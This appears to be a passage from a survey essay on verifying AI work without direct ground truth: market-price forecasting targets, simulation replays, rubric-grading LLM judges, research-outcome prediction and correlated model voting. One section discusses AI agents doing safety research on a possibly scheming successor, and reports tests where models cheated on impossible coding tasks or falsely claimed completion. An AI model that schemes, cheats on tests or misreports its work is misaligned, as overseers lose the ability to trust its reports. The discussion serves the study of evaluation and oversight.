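| Qwen 7B | −1.00 | −0.41 |

After training, model size made no clear difference to accuracy, and Levy suspects the news summaries were by then limiting it. One summary wrongly reported that a ceasefire between Israel and Iran had already broken down in a way that settled the question, and the trained model gave a probability of 100% when the market price was 0.6%. With longer summaries, Claude improved more than the small models did.

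These results show that a small model can learn to reproduce market prices. They don't show that prices are better training targets than outcomes, because Levy's experiments with real outcomes used different questions and a different source of information. They also don't show that the trained models predict events better than Claude, because the score measures agreement with the market.

EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* reports on an analysis of about a million questions from four forecasting platforms. The analysis found that forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. A model trained on market prices would learn that bias too. Matching event rates on average is also a weak requirement, because a platform could meet it by quoting the base rate for every question.

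Market prices are hard to beat. ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI and human forecasters, gives its forecasters the current price on market questions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August 2026 had demonstrably beaten that price, after allowing for the number of tests. But a forecaster that is worse than the market overall can still have information that the price doesn't reflect. In a simulation by Turtel and colleagues, bets based on a 14-billion-parameter model's forecasts won 11.8 percentage points more often than prices implied on questions where the market was between 40% and 60%. Rewarding a model only for matching the price gives it no reward for finding such errors.

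### Replaying a simulated world

A simulation can be replayed to estimate how likely an event was. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) pauses a simulated world, gives models a written report on its state, and asks them what will happen next. It then restarts the world from the same point 1,000 times with different random seeds. The share of replays in which an event happens estimates its true probability, *q*, to within about 3 percentage points when *q* is 0.7. For most yes/no questions, a forecast of probability *p* is scored as (*p* − *q*)², the part of the Brier score that the forecaster controls.

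Knowing an event's probability can reveal forecasting errors that a single outcome would hide. In a version of the city-building game SimCity, 24 models forecast 940 rare events, such as particular disasters, whose average probability was 1.5%. Every model's average forecast was too high, ranging from 5% to 30%.

The method assumes that the simulator's probabilities are a fair standard for someone who has read only the report. But the replays start from the complete state of the world, including details the report leaves out, so even a perfect reader might not reach a score of zero. Lee and colleagues checked how much of the models' error this could explain in a simulated epidemic. Standard epidemic equations, using only the report, beat 17 of the 24 models. Much of the models' error there was therefore avoidable.

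It also assumes that skill in a game carries over to the world. There is some evidence that weaknesses carry over. In Freeciv, a game in which civilisations compete, quantities exceeded the models' 75th-percentile forecasts 56% of the time at the longest horizon, instead of at most 25%. On historical US measles data, the figure was 82% at 20 weeks. The models' ranking on the simulated questions also correlated strongly with two leaderboards for real forecasts (0.90 and 0.86) but much less with ForecastBench (0.37). No one has yet tested whether training on replays would improve real forecasts.

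### Tolerance bands

Many forecasts are quantities, such as how long a train delay will last. For these, a verifier can accept any answer within a fixed distance of the truth. Fang, Zha and Di (2025), in *Do Math-Reasoning LLMs Help Predict the Impact of Public Transit Events?*, trained language models to predict the length of disruptions from New York transit alerts. An all-or-nothing reward for answers within that distance worked worse than a reward that gave more credit for closer answers. In one comparison, the all-or-nothing reward lowered the share of predictions within 5 minutes of the truth by about a tenth.

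The best trained model was within 5 minutes 47% of the time, against 35% for the strongest conventional regression, but its average error was 40 minutes, against the regression's 31. This follows from the reward, which scored all errors over 5 minutes the same, whether they were half an hour or three hours. The best strategy under that reward is to predict where outcomes are most concentrated and accept an occasional very large error. For these delays, that meant predicting short ones (the median was 13 minutes and the mean 43).

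A band therefore assumes that being close is all that matters, and it does nothing about outcome noise, because a single delay still decides the reward. It also gives no credit for knowing how uncertain the answer is. Asking for several percentiles and scoring each with a proper rule, as Lee and colleagues do for quantities, avoids that problem. (Another family of checks tests whether a forecaster's probabilities contradict one another, which requires no outcome but can't expose a consistent mistake.)

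### AI and professional forecasters

The noise in single outcomes also limits how precisely anyone can rank forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the latest contest on the forecasting platform Metaculus between a team of ten professionals and a team of the ten best AI bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, down from 20.0 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026.

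The summer result is a statistical tie, with a *p*-value of 0.935. That implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, so a true lead of 6 points for either team would also fit the data. Confirming that a lead of 0.26 points is real would take roughly 600 times as many questions. But the bots' improvement since mid-2025 is far too large to be luck. Four of the ten professionals still ranked individually above every bot.

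In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* listed several AI systems whose accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record. But the human forecasts dated from 2024, and the institute extrapolated from them to compare performance on newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving AI systems with a fixed human baseline. The Metaculus contest also ended in a tie, and it doesn't have that weakness because its professionals are still competing.

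### Why decisions are harder

Every forecast of rain for a given day can be scored against that day's weather, even when the forecasts disagree, but a decision reveals only the outcome of the option chosen. A doctor who prescribes one drug never learns how the patient would have done on another. A bank learns which borrowers default, but not which rejected applicants would have repaid, so it can't count its false negatives.

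Outcome bias is the tendency to rate a decision more highly because it turned out well, even if the decision-maker could not have known it would. Suppose one drug cures 70% of patients and another cures 60%, and a verifier approves the doctor's choice whenever the patient recovers. It approves 70% of the right choices and 60% of the wrong ones, which gives it a *J* of 0.1. The verifier makes these errors even though it identifies every recovery correctly, because recovery is the wrong ground truth for the quality of the choice.

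When similar decisions come up often, a randomised trial solves the problem. With about 180 patients on each drug, the expected difference in cure rates equals two standard errors. Random assignment is essential because if doctors keep the better drug for their sickest patients, it can look worse than the other no matter how many cases they collect.

A merger or a peace offer allows no such trial. One option is to ask for conditional forecasts, such as the chance that profits rise if the merger goes ahead and the chance if it doesn't. But only the forecast for the chosen option can be scored, so an adviser could be badly wrong about every option the company rejects without its score suffering. Even the scored forecast may not isolate the effect of the decision, because companies tend to merge in circumstances that affect profits anyway. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, lists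 conditional forecasts among the remaining challenges for AI forecasters, which now match top humans on traditional questions.

A simulation can show the outcomes of both choices. Lee and colleagues simulated the same outbreak with and without a vaccination campaign and asked models to predict infections in each case. All 23 models that gave complete answers did better than a baseline that ignored the vaccine. The models had more trouble judging how much to revise a forecast in light of new information. In the strategy game Freeciv, they could revise their forecasts after receiving a true fact about the future. When the fact mattered, they revised in the right direction about nine times in ten, but they misjudged the size of the change so often that the revised forecasts were, on average, no better than the originals.

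Good forecasts don't guarantee good decisions, because a decision also depends on the stakes. If a treatment is worth giving whenever its chance of success exceeds 50%, forecasts of 60% and 70% lead to the same choice, so there is no need to spend the 340 questions it takes to tell them apart. If the threshold is 65%, the treatment is worth giving at 70% but not at 60%.

A decision that happens once can still be graded on what the decision-maker knew at the time, including the alternatives, their probabilities and the stakes. Ideally the judge grades it before learning the result, which rules out outcome bias. Whether the grade is accurate then depends on whether the judge can tell a sound plan from one that is only well written.

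## Language-model judges and rubrics

Some work never produces an outcome that anyone can score. For example, a bank may commission a valuation of a company and then decide not to buy it, or a research report may only summarise what others have found. Other work has outcomes that come years too late to be useful. In both cases, a judge, often a language model, has to assess the work itself.

### How rubric grading works

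A judge that gives one overall grade to a long piece of work can easily miss a serious error. A rubric breaks the grading into many smaller questions. BankerToolBench, for example, is a set of 100 tasks from the work of junior investment bankers, such as building the financial model for a merger. Each task would take a banker about five hours. An AI agent gets instructions, a folder of source files and access to market data, and must deliver finished spreadsheets and slides.

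Experts write a rubric for each task, typically with about 100 yes-or-no criteria. One might require a figure to be within 5% of $102.1 billion, and another might require the charts in the slides to match the spreadsheet. Each criterion is weighted by importance. When the agent finishes, the judge inspects the files and anything else the agent changed, such as emails it sent. It marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the grade is normally the weighted share of criteria met.

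A judge can give the wrong grade by misapplying a criterion. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding assistant that had hidden instructions never to reveal secret keys or mention that rule. When a user asked for a key, the assistant refused and cited the rule. This failed a criterion against quoting or paraphrasing the hidden instructions, but the judge marked the criterion as met because the key had stayed secret.

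The grade can also be wrong when the judge applies every criterion correctly, if the criteria omit something important. A merger model could satisfy 100 criteria about formulas and labels and still depend on a growth forecast that no banker would believe. Having experts mark the same work against the same rubric reveals misapplied criteria but not missing ones, because the experts are answering the same questions as the judge. Finding missing criteria takes evidence from outside the rubric, such as whether high grades predict good results.

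### How often judges misapply criteria

Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, compared language-model judges with bankers. Their dataset, BankerVerifierBench, contains one AI attempt at each of 24 BankerToolBench tasks. Two practising investment bankers independently marked all 2,464 criteria and agreed on 92.1% of them. A senior reviewer settled the disagreements and corrected other marks where necessary.

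Dücker and colleagues then tested their verifier, Gandalf, against three existing ones. They also ran all four on OpenClaw, an internal set of 396 criteria for personal tasks such as managing a calendar.

| Verifier | How it inspects the work | Errors, banking | Errors, OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf | Works in the agent's environment and chooses its own steps | 9.2% | 5.3% |
| Archipelago | Reads text extracted from the changed files | 10.3% | 21.8% |
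| AutoRubric | Reads the record of the agent's actions, without the files | 11.1% | 7.6% |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | Opens files in a fixed workflow | 18.5% | 19.8% |

The two bankers disagreed on about 8% of the criteria. If they rarely made the same mistake, each was wrong on about 4%, so Gandalf probably erred about twice as often as a single banker.

The main score in the comparison is F1, the harmonic mean of the share of unmet criteria that the judge catches and the share of its "unmet" marks that are right. Plain accuracy would overrate a judge that passed everything. Because 66.3% of the banking criteria were met, such a judge would have 66.3% accuracy on them but an F1 of zero.

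With Gemini 3 Flash, Gandalf had an F1 of 0.864 and cost $9.81 for all 24 tasks. Archipelago, the strongest of the existing verifiers, reached 0.852 for $46.73. The gap was much wider with GPT-5.4, at 0.892 for $49.46 against 0.765 for $144.64. A newer model doesn't always make a better judge, as Gandalf scored 0.849 with GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.883 with the older and cheaper GPT-5.4-Mini.

Gandalf's F1 and error rate imply that it accepts about 93% of met criteria and 13% of unmet ones, which gives it a *J* of 0.80. If its errors fell evenly across criteria of equal weight, work that met a share *s* of them would get an average grade of 0.13 + 0.80*s*. Work that met 60% would average 61%, and work that met 70% would average 69%, so a 10-point lead would shrink to 8 points. If the errors were also independent, they would add noise with a standard deviation of about 3 points to a grade based on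 100 criteria.

Gandalf's error rate depends on the type of check. It was wrong on 4.8% of criteria about whether a figure was copied correctly, 15.4% of those that required tracing a value from one place to another, and 16.1% of those about visual presentation. An improvement in the layout of an agent's slides is therefore harder to detect than an improvement in how accurately it copies figures.

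Gandalf follows three design principles. The judge is an agent that decides which files to open and what to calculate for each criterion. It works in the same environment as the original agent, where it can read the work but not change it. The files stay in their native formats because converting a spreadsheet to text can destroy its formulas. The judge also accepts written guidance on the conventions of the field, such as how accountants use plus and minus signs.

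The OpenClaw results support giving the judge access to the environment. Many of those tasks depend on whether the agent sent a message or created an event, and Archipelago's file snapshots seem to capture that poorly. But AutoRubric, which read only the record of actions, came close to Gandalf at less than a fifth of the cost.

The evidence for the individual principles is weaker. Removing the guidance, the environment's specialised data tools or both left F1 between 0.873 and 0.881, and Dücker and colleagues couldn't distinguish those differences from chance. Guidance made Gandalf stricter, so it caught more unmet criteria but also wrongly failed more met ones. The data tools may have added little because the agent had already saved much of the data and many criteria include the expected number. No experiment isolated the effect of letting the judge choose its own steps.

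### Research reports and code

Peng and colleagues tested 18 language models as judges of research reports and of records of coding agents at work. Their benchmark, RuVerBench, has 2,458 criteria with human labels. The reports average 7,100 tokens, and the coding records average 49,400. The researchers scored each model by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of met criteria it accepts and the share of unmet criteria it rejects. This equals (1 + *J*)/2, so a useless judge scores 50%.

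| Judge | Research reports | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| Human reference | 94.5% | 90.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7% | 86.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% | 85.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model | 88.1% | 71.6% |

The best models were about as accurate as people, but no single model was best at both kinds of work. The best coding score corresponds to a *J* of 0.79, almost the same as Gandalf's *J* on banking.

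These scores probably overstate accuracy in ordinary use, because Peng and colleagues first removed about 6% of the criteria as ambiguous or impossible to verify, such as a demand for the "most up-to-date" information with no date given. A judge in ordinary use has to mark those criteria too.

The judges tended either to give full credit for partial evidence or to add requirements that the criterion didn't contain. GPT-5.4 was strict about code and often treated optional steps as compulsory, while Gemini and Claude were more likely to overlook a missing step. The three models' errors overlapped by only 16% on research reports and 21% on coding, which is a reason to consider a panel of different judges. Repeating one judge's vote helped up to about three to five votes. After that, the remaining errors were mostly ones that the judge made every time.

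The wording of the instructions also affects scores, but not in a consistent direction. Telling judges to require explicit and complete evidence raised one model's coding score by 11.8 points and lowered another's by 9.2.

Having a judge mark several criteria at once can save money. When Peng and colleagues put four or five coding criteria in one request, every model they tested became less accurate, often by more than 10 points. Gandalf, by contrast, did slightly better with 16 criteria per session (an F1 of 0.880) than with four (0.870) or 64 (0.858). This may be because Gandalf can go back to the files for each criterion, while the judges in RuVerBench had to answer from one long transcript.

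### Whether expert reviews predict results

None of these figures measure whether the criteria were the right ones. Research ideas make this testable, because reviewers can grade an idea before someone runs the experiment.

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas for new ways of prompting language models. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas, and an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had produced the other 24. Expert reviewers had already scored the ideas in an earlier study. Each researcher received a random idea from their preferred topics, spent about 100 hours on it and wrote a short paper. A new group of 58 reviewers then scored the papers without knowing where the ideas came from.

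| Average score out of 10 | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.8 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Excitement | 5.7 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Effectiveness | 6.0 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Overall | 5.4 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

Reviewers clearly preferred the AI ideas before the experiments, but not afterwards. The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. It is less certain that the human ideas ended up better. Their lead is statistically significant if every review counts as an independent observation, but not if each idea counts once. Counting each idea once is safer because several reviewers scored each paper.

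Within each group, the first scores were also poor predictors of which ideas would do well. Their correlations with the later scores ranged from −0.32 to 0.21. These estimates are imprecise because there were so few ideas. For the AI ideas' overall score, the correlation was −0.09, with a 95% interval from roughly −0.5 to 0.3, so the first scores could still have been modestly predictive. The later scores were also opinions, although the reviewers had experimental results by then.

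Much of the problem was missing criteria. The first reviewers often assumed that a method would work and asked how interesting that would be. They almost never considered whether it needed too much computing power or lacked a comparison with strong existing methods, both of which later counted against papers. Si and colleagues also checked whether changes to the experiments explained the drop. The experiments for six AI ideas had omitted a planned human evaluation because it was too expensive, but excluding those ideas did not change the result.

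### Models that predict experiments

Predicting which of two ideas will do better is a simpler task. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, collected pairs of competing ideas from published papers, along with their benchmark results. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and gave it a tool for finding earlier papers. The model picked the better-performing idea in 77% of 1,585 new pairs, each with at least one idea published after the model's training data ended.

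They also asked 25 researchers to judge 45 of the pairs, with five judging each pair. The majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), and the system was right on 29 (64.4%). The sample is too small to show that experts have no skill, since the standard error is about 7.5 points. Individual experts agreed with the majority 75% of the time, not much more than the 69% expected if all five had tossed coins, so most of their errors look more like guesswork than a common bias. A separate test did find one bias, since impressive mathematics often misled the experts into choosing the weaker idea.

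The system also relied partly on superficial features. Wen and colleagues had a language model propose features that might reveal the winner, such as a more specialised method, and kept 289. Accuracy averaged 81% when the feature pointed to the right answer and 69% when it pointed to the wrong one. The system was also tested on 33 pairs, each matching an unpublished idea from the study by Si and colleagues with an existing method. It got 21 right, and random guessing would get at least that many right about 8% of the time.

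Without fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 scored about 52%. Wen and colleagues describe this as no better than chance, which may be too harsh because they asked about each pair twice, in both orders, and counted inconsistent answers as wrong. Under that rule, independent guesses would score only 25%.

Later work suggests that training data matters more than model size. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on results from public leaderboards. It chose the better idea 77.1% of the time on their test, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5.

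A model can also learn from past results by reading them, without any training. For *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compiled 2,653 records of experiments on training and running language models, which had used about 172,000 hours of GPU time. They asked Claude Opus 5 to predict the gain from changes it hadn't seen. Across five research settings, the rank correlation between predicted and actual gains averaged 0.51 with no past results and 0.77 with results from the same setting. In one of the settings they tried 13 models, and the worst model with past results predicted better than the best model without them.

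These predictions helped decide which experiments to run. When the model chose three of 16 candidates, access to past results led to an average 58% reduction in the gain lost by missing the best one. In a longer search with 24 experiments, past results raised the best final gain by 15.8%. But most of the experiments used small models, and advice from one setting can mislead in another. A simple statistical method predicted that a variant of the Muon optimiser would help a program called Nanochat, because similar changes had helped elsewhere. The variant made Nanochat worse, because Nanochat already used Muon. The language model predicted that decline almost exactly without any past results.

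Predictions in the natural sciences are less accurate. In *SciPredict* (2026), models correctly predicted 14% to 26% of experimental outcomes, and human experts about 20%. Unlike the models, the experts could tell which outcomes they were able to predict. They were right 80% of the time on the questions they considered most predictable and 5% of the time on those they considered least predictable. A judge with poor average accuracy is still useful if it can identify the predictable cases, because the rest can be tested in the laboratory.

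(Leaks are a risk in all such tests, since a model may have read the answer. *Science Prediction Universe* (2026) addresses this with a collection of experiments whose results stay hidden until the model has committed to a prediction.)

### Errors that nobody catches

In all of these cases, somebody could eventually run the experiment. Bowkis and colleagues consider whether a new AI is scheming, meaning that it pursues a hidden goal, which would be dangerous to test decisively. Under the plan they examine, AI agents do much of the safety research on their own successor. People and agents then combine the results into a probability that the successor isn't scheming, and the decision to deploy it depends on that probability. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the conclusion could be confident and wrong even if the agents are honest.

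One way this could happen is through errors in individual studies. Researchers study safer substitutes for the real system, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and then somebody has to judge what the results imply about the real system. If people make systematic errors in that judgement, agents trained on human feedback will learn the same errors, and human reviewers will approve the agents' conclusions.

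The conclusion could also be wrong even if every study is sound, because the studies share an assumption that may be false. Suppose an AI has a 50% chance of being a schemer, and each of ten studies has an 80% chance of a favourable result if the AI is safe and a 40% chance if it is scheming. If the studies are independent and all ten are favourable, the probability of scheming falls to about 0.1%. If there is instead a 10% chance that all ten share a false assumption that would make a scheming AI pass as often as a safe one, the probability falls only to about 9%, and another hundred studies with the same assumption would barely change it.

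People make these mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect them to be harder to find in AI research. Training on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to check for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test to the model taking it. Copies of one model are likely to share blind spots, and they can produce far more research than people have time to read. Eventually, some of their arguments may be too hard for people to follow.

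There is good evidence that current models produce misleading work. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. The evidence that people will miss such errors is weaker, because somebody caught these cases. The study by Si and colleagues is more relevant to that question, since expert reviewers preferred AI ideas that turned out to be no better than human ones, although experiments exposed that mistake too.

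### Can ordinary science correct the errors?

The strongest reply relies on that kind of correction, and it came a year before the argument itself. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, points out that physicists and biologists also have to interpret ambiguous results, and that their fields have made clear progress anyway. Further experiments can refute a wrong interpretation by testing its predictions. Much research on AI safety works the same way. If someone claims to have found the circuit behind a model's false explanations, others can alter that circuit and see whether the explanations change. Researchers can also inspect a model's internals more freely than a living brain, and repeat experiments at computer speed.

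The reply also requires less than certainty. Carlsmith wants AI that does safety research as well as the best human experts, so the judges only need to recognise work of that standard. Such an AI could then run a huge number of experiments on how to evaluate harder work. For example, researchers could train it on problems they can check and test it on harder ones they can also check, to learn how far its reliability extends.

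This view can hold even if researchers judge individual ideas poorly. Researchers who pick successful ideas no better than chance can still make progress if they run the experiments and abandon the ideas that fail. The reply is therefore strong for errors in individual studies that later experiments can expose.

The argument is weaker for the final decision about whether the evidence makes an AI safe enough to deploy. That decision is partly what Carlsmith calls "conceptual" work, which people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about it, and he concedes that humans have a poor record at it. A failed experiment in ordinary research loses time, but a wrong decision about deployment might not allow a second attempt. The disagreement is mainly about how much conceptual work remains after the experiments. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that building the first expert-level AI researchers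 won't require major conceptual advances.

A rubric breaks the decision into smaller questions, which may help if each is easier to judge than the whole. Bowkis and colleagues see two obstacles. Some of the smaller questions will still need difficult judgements, such as how relevant an experiment on a weaker model is. Somebody also has to combine the answers, which are probabilities that may all be wrong for the same reason, and a weighted sum of marks doesn't account for such shared errors.

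Both sides propose testing the reviewers, for instance by planting mistakes in research and measuring whether people find more of them with AI help. Failing such a test would be a clear warning, but passing would be harder to interpret, because people can only plant mistakes that somebody has thought of.

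## Agreement between samples and between models

When nobody can check an answer directly, people often collect several answers, from one model or several, and trust the most common one. Agreement is often good evidence that an answer is correct, but it can be poor evidence when the answers share a source of error.

### The jury theorem

The case for voting goes back to the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose voters answer a yes-or-no question, each has the same chance of being right, above one half, and they err independently. As more voters join, the majority's chance of being right approaches 100%. If each voter is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time with three voters, 90% with nine, and about 98% with 25.

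The theorem also implies that adding voters makes the majority less accurate when each voter is usually wrong. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, a majority of nine is right 27% of the time, and the majority of a very large group is almost certain to be wrong.

Both things happen when one model answers many questions, many times each. On any one question, the most common answer settles on whatever the model is most likely to say, and after that more samples change nothing. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, reports that majority votes among samples from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, stay near 43% accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems. Yet for 98% of the problems, the right answer appears somewhere among the samples. (Some systems also use such votes as a training reward, which risks reinforcing the model's favourite mistakes.)

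A wrong answer can win a large majority only if most of the errors fall on it. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) derives a threshold from this. If the most common wrong answer never accounts for more than half of a model's errors, its probability can't exceed 50%, so any answer with a higher probability must be right. If it never accounts for more than a third, the threshold drops to a third. But if all the errors can fall on one answer, no level of agreement is enough. That may be common in multiple-choice tests, where a single plausible option can attract every sample, as *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) notes. Setting the threshold requires measuring how concentrated the errors are on tasks with known answers, and the result may not carry over to other tasks.

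### Nine judges worth two

Asking different models is an obvious way to make the errors more independent. How well it works depends on ρ, the average correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the judges always err on the same items. The average of *k* correlated votes is as noisy as the average of a smaller number of independent ones, the effective number of votes:

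effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

As *k* grows, this approaches 1/ρ. With a correlation of 0.25, for example, a panel of any size is equivalent to fewer than four independent votes.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the correlation for nine models from seven families. Each model classified 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. The label that most of 100 human annotators chose counted as correct. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent votes. At the same correlation, a hundred judges would be equivalent to 2.52.

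All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been 0.04. The judges were unanimous on 319 items. They were right on 290 of those (90.9%) and all chose the same wrong label on the other 29. Split verdicts were right 63.1% of the time, so agreement was evidence that a verdict was right, but Kohli calculates that independent judges would have been right on more than 99.9% of their unanimous verdicts.

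The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the items, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. A simulated panel with the same error rates but independent errors was right on about 94%. On three other sets of items, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points. Finding the best judge requires labelled items, so a panel can still be a sensible choice for someone who has none.

Kohli tried several remedies, but rewording the instructions and changing the temperature made almost no difference. Asking the judges to reason before answering made their errors slightly more correlated, which lowered the panel's value to 1.94 votes. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy, or by a standard statistical estimate of it, recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation.

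The study's numbers may not fully apply elsewhere, partly because its judges were models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are well behind the current best. Many of the items are also ambiguous, so some "errors" may be reasonable readings that most annotators didn't share. But ambiguity isn't the main reason the nine judges were worth so few votes, because they were still worth only 2.67 on the 179 items where at least 80% of annotators agreed.

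Anyone who relies on a panel can run a similar test on it. *JuryProbe* (2026) describes how to plant errors in factual claims, measure how often all the judges miss the same one, and compare that rate with the rate expected if the judges erred independently. If the measured rate is much higher, the panel's agreement is not enough reason to accept a claim, and somebody should check the claim against a source.

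### When asking again lowers precision

Asking a judge about the same answer several times and taking the majority verdict can lower precision. Iyengar derives the exact condition under which this happens.

Each answer has its own probability of passing a single call to the judge. Taking the majority of many calls pushes this probability towards 0 or 1, so a wrong answer that passes 75% of single calls passes the majority vote almost every time. Suppose there are 1,000 answers, 400 right and 600 wrong. Of the wrong answers, 360 are plausible and each pass 75% of calls, while the other 240 each pass 5%. The effect of repeating calls depends on how the judge treats the right answers. In case A, it accepts the same 90% of them on every call and rejects the other 10% on every call. In case B, each right answer passes 60% of calls.

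| Calls per answer | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted, A | Precision, A | Right answers accepted, B | Precision, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 282 | 360 | 56% | 240 | 46% |
| 3 | 305 | 360 | 54% | 259 | 46% |
| Very many | 360 | 360 | 50% | 400 | 53% |

Precision falls when

*F*<sub>*k*</sub> / *F*<sub>1</sub> > *T*<sub>*k*</sub> / *T*<sub>1</sub>,

where *F* and *T* are the false-positive and true-positive rates and the subscript is the number of calls. In other words, majority voting has to multiply false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. With very many calls, false acceptances rise by a factor of 1.28 in both cases. True acceptances don't change in case A, so precision falls. In case B they rise by a factor of 1.67, and precision improves even though the judge accepts more wrong answers than before.

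Iyengar then checked the condition on real verdicts from eight language-model judges, treating each call as going to one of the eight at random. On MATH-500, increasing the number of calls from one to nine raised the acceptance rate for wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, a factor of 1.052, and for right answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, a factor of 1.026. The condition therefore held for the pooled answers, and for 61% of the individual problems. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, and voting can't remove these errors.

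On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, voting cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised the acceptance of right ones by 7%. Precision rose on 86% of the questions.

On MATH-500, making nine calls instead of one barely changed average precision per problem and changed the share of problems solved by between −0.3 and +0.1 points, so the extra calls mostly wasted money. On GPQA, nine calls produced a gain of up to 4.8 points, so it is worth measuring the effect on a labelled sample before deciding how many calls to make.

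### A vote that lost and a vote that won

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions with four options each. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. Some of this agreement would happen by chance, since each question had only three wrong options.

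Manrique and colleagues conclude that consensus can't make answers more reliable. They add that the group "knows" the answer but the vote fails to recover it, since at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. That figure is weak evidence of knowledge, because 15 random guesses among four options would include the right one 98.7% of the time.

The evidence for consensus comes from *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026). One model, Qwen3-235B, produced 12 candidate answers to each problem. A "jury" of four models from different companies, including Qwen3-235B, then solved the problem independently, without seeing the candidates. The jury's most common answer determined which candidate was selected. Liu compared this method with four reward models, which are trained to score solutions. AIME is a mathematics competition.

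| Percentage of problems right | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common of the 12 candidates | 95.2 | 36.7 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 92.8 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 29.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 94.6 | 50.0 | 33.3 | 32.3 |
| AceMath-72B-RM | 95.6 | 56.7 | 36.7 | 30.3 |
| ThinkPRM-14B | 93.6 | 33.3 | 36.7 | 26.8 |
| Four-model jury | 96.6 | 56.7 | 40.0 | 35.9 |
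| Perfect selection | 98.6 | 56.7 | 43.3 | 53.0 |

The jury came first or tied for first on every set. On MATH-500 and GPQA, it clearly beat three of the four reward models, but its lead over the strongest one was small enough to be due to chance. Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so a single problem changes a score by 3.3 points. The GPQA scores are not far above the 25% expected from guessing, which makes that set a poor test of any method.

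The two studies conflict less than they appear to, partly because they compare the vote with different things. In the Colombian study, the vote did better than 11 of the 15 models and beat the average model by about 10 points. It lost to the best model because it gave models that were right 58% of the time the same weight as the best one. Liu acknowledges that a vote doesn't beat the strongest member when the members' abilities are very unequal. The table compares the jury with reward models and repeated samples of one model.

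On AIME 2024, the jury's own most common answer was right on 70.0% of the problems, although only 56.7% of the problems had a right answer among the 12 candidates. Some jurors evidently solved problems that the original model couldn't, so part of the jury's advantage may come from including models that are better at math. But this probably isn't the whole explanation, because when Liu matched panels for size and average accuracy, different models still scored 12.5 to 16.7 points higher on AIME 2024 than one model sampled repeatedly.

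The type of question matters too. In Liu's study, the errors of models from different families had an average correlation of 0.47, higher than in Kohli's. By the formula, the four jurors were worth only 1.7 votes. Repeated samples of one model had a correlation of 0.68, so no number of them would be worth more than 1.5 votes. The jury could still work because the correlation measures only whether two models fail on the same problem, not whether they give the same wrong answer. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. If two jurors are right and the other two make different mistakes, the right answer wins with half the votes.

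The four jurors never all gave the same wrong answer on an AIME problem, but they did on 0.4% of MATH-500 problems, 3.0% of GPQA and 14.3% of MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge. Liu attributes the MMLU-Pro rate to the test's ten-option format, but GPQA has only four options, so shared misconceptions are probably part of the cause. Unanimity was close to proof on MATH-500, where unanimous answers were right 99.5% of the time, but weaker evidence on GPQA (76.9%) and MMLU-Pro (70.2%).

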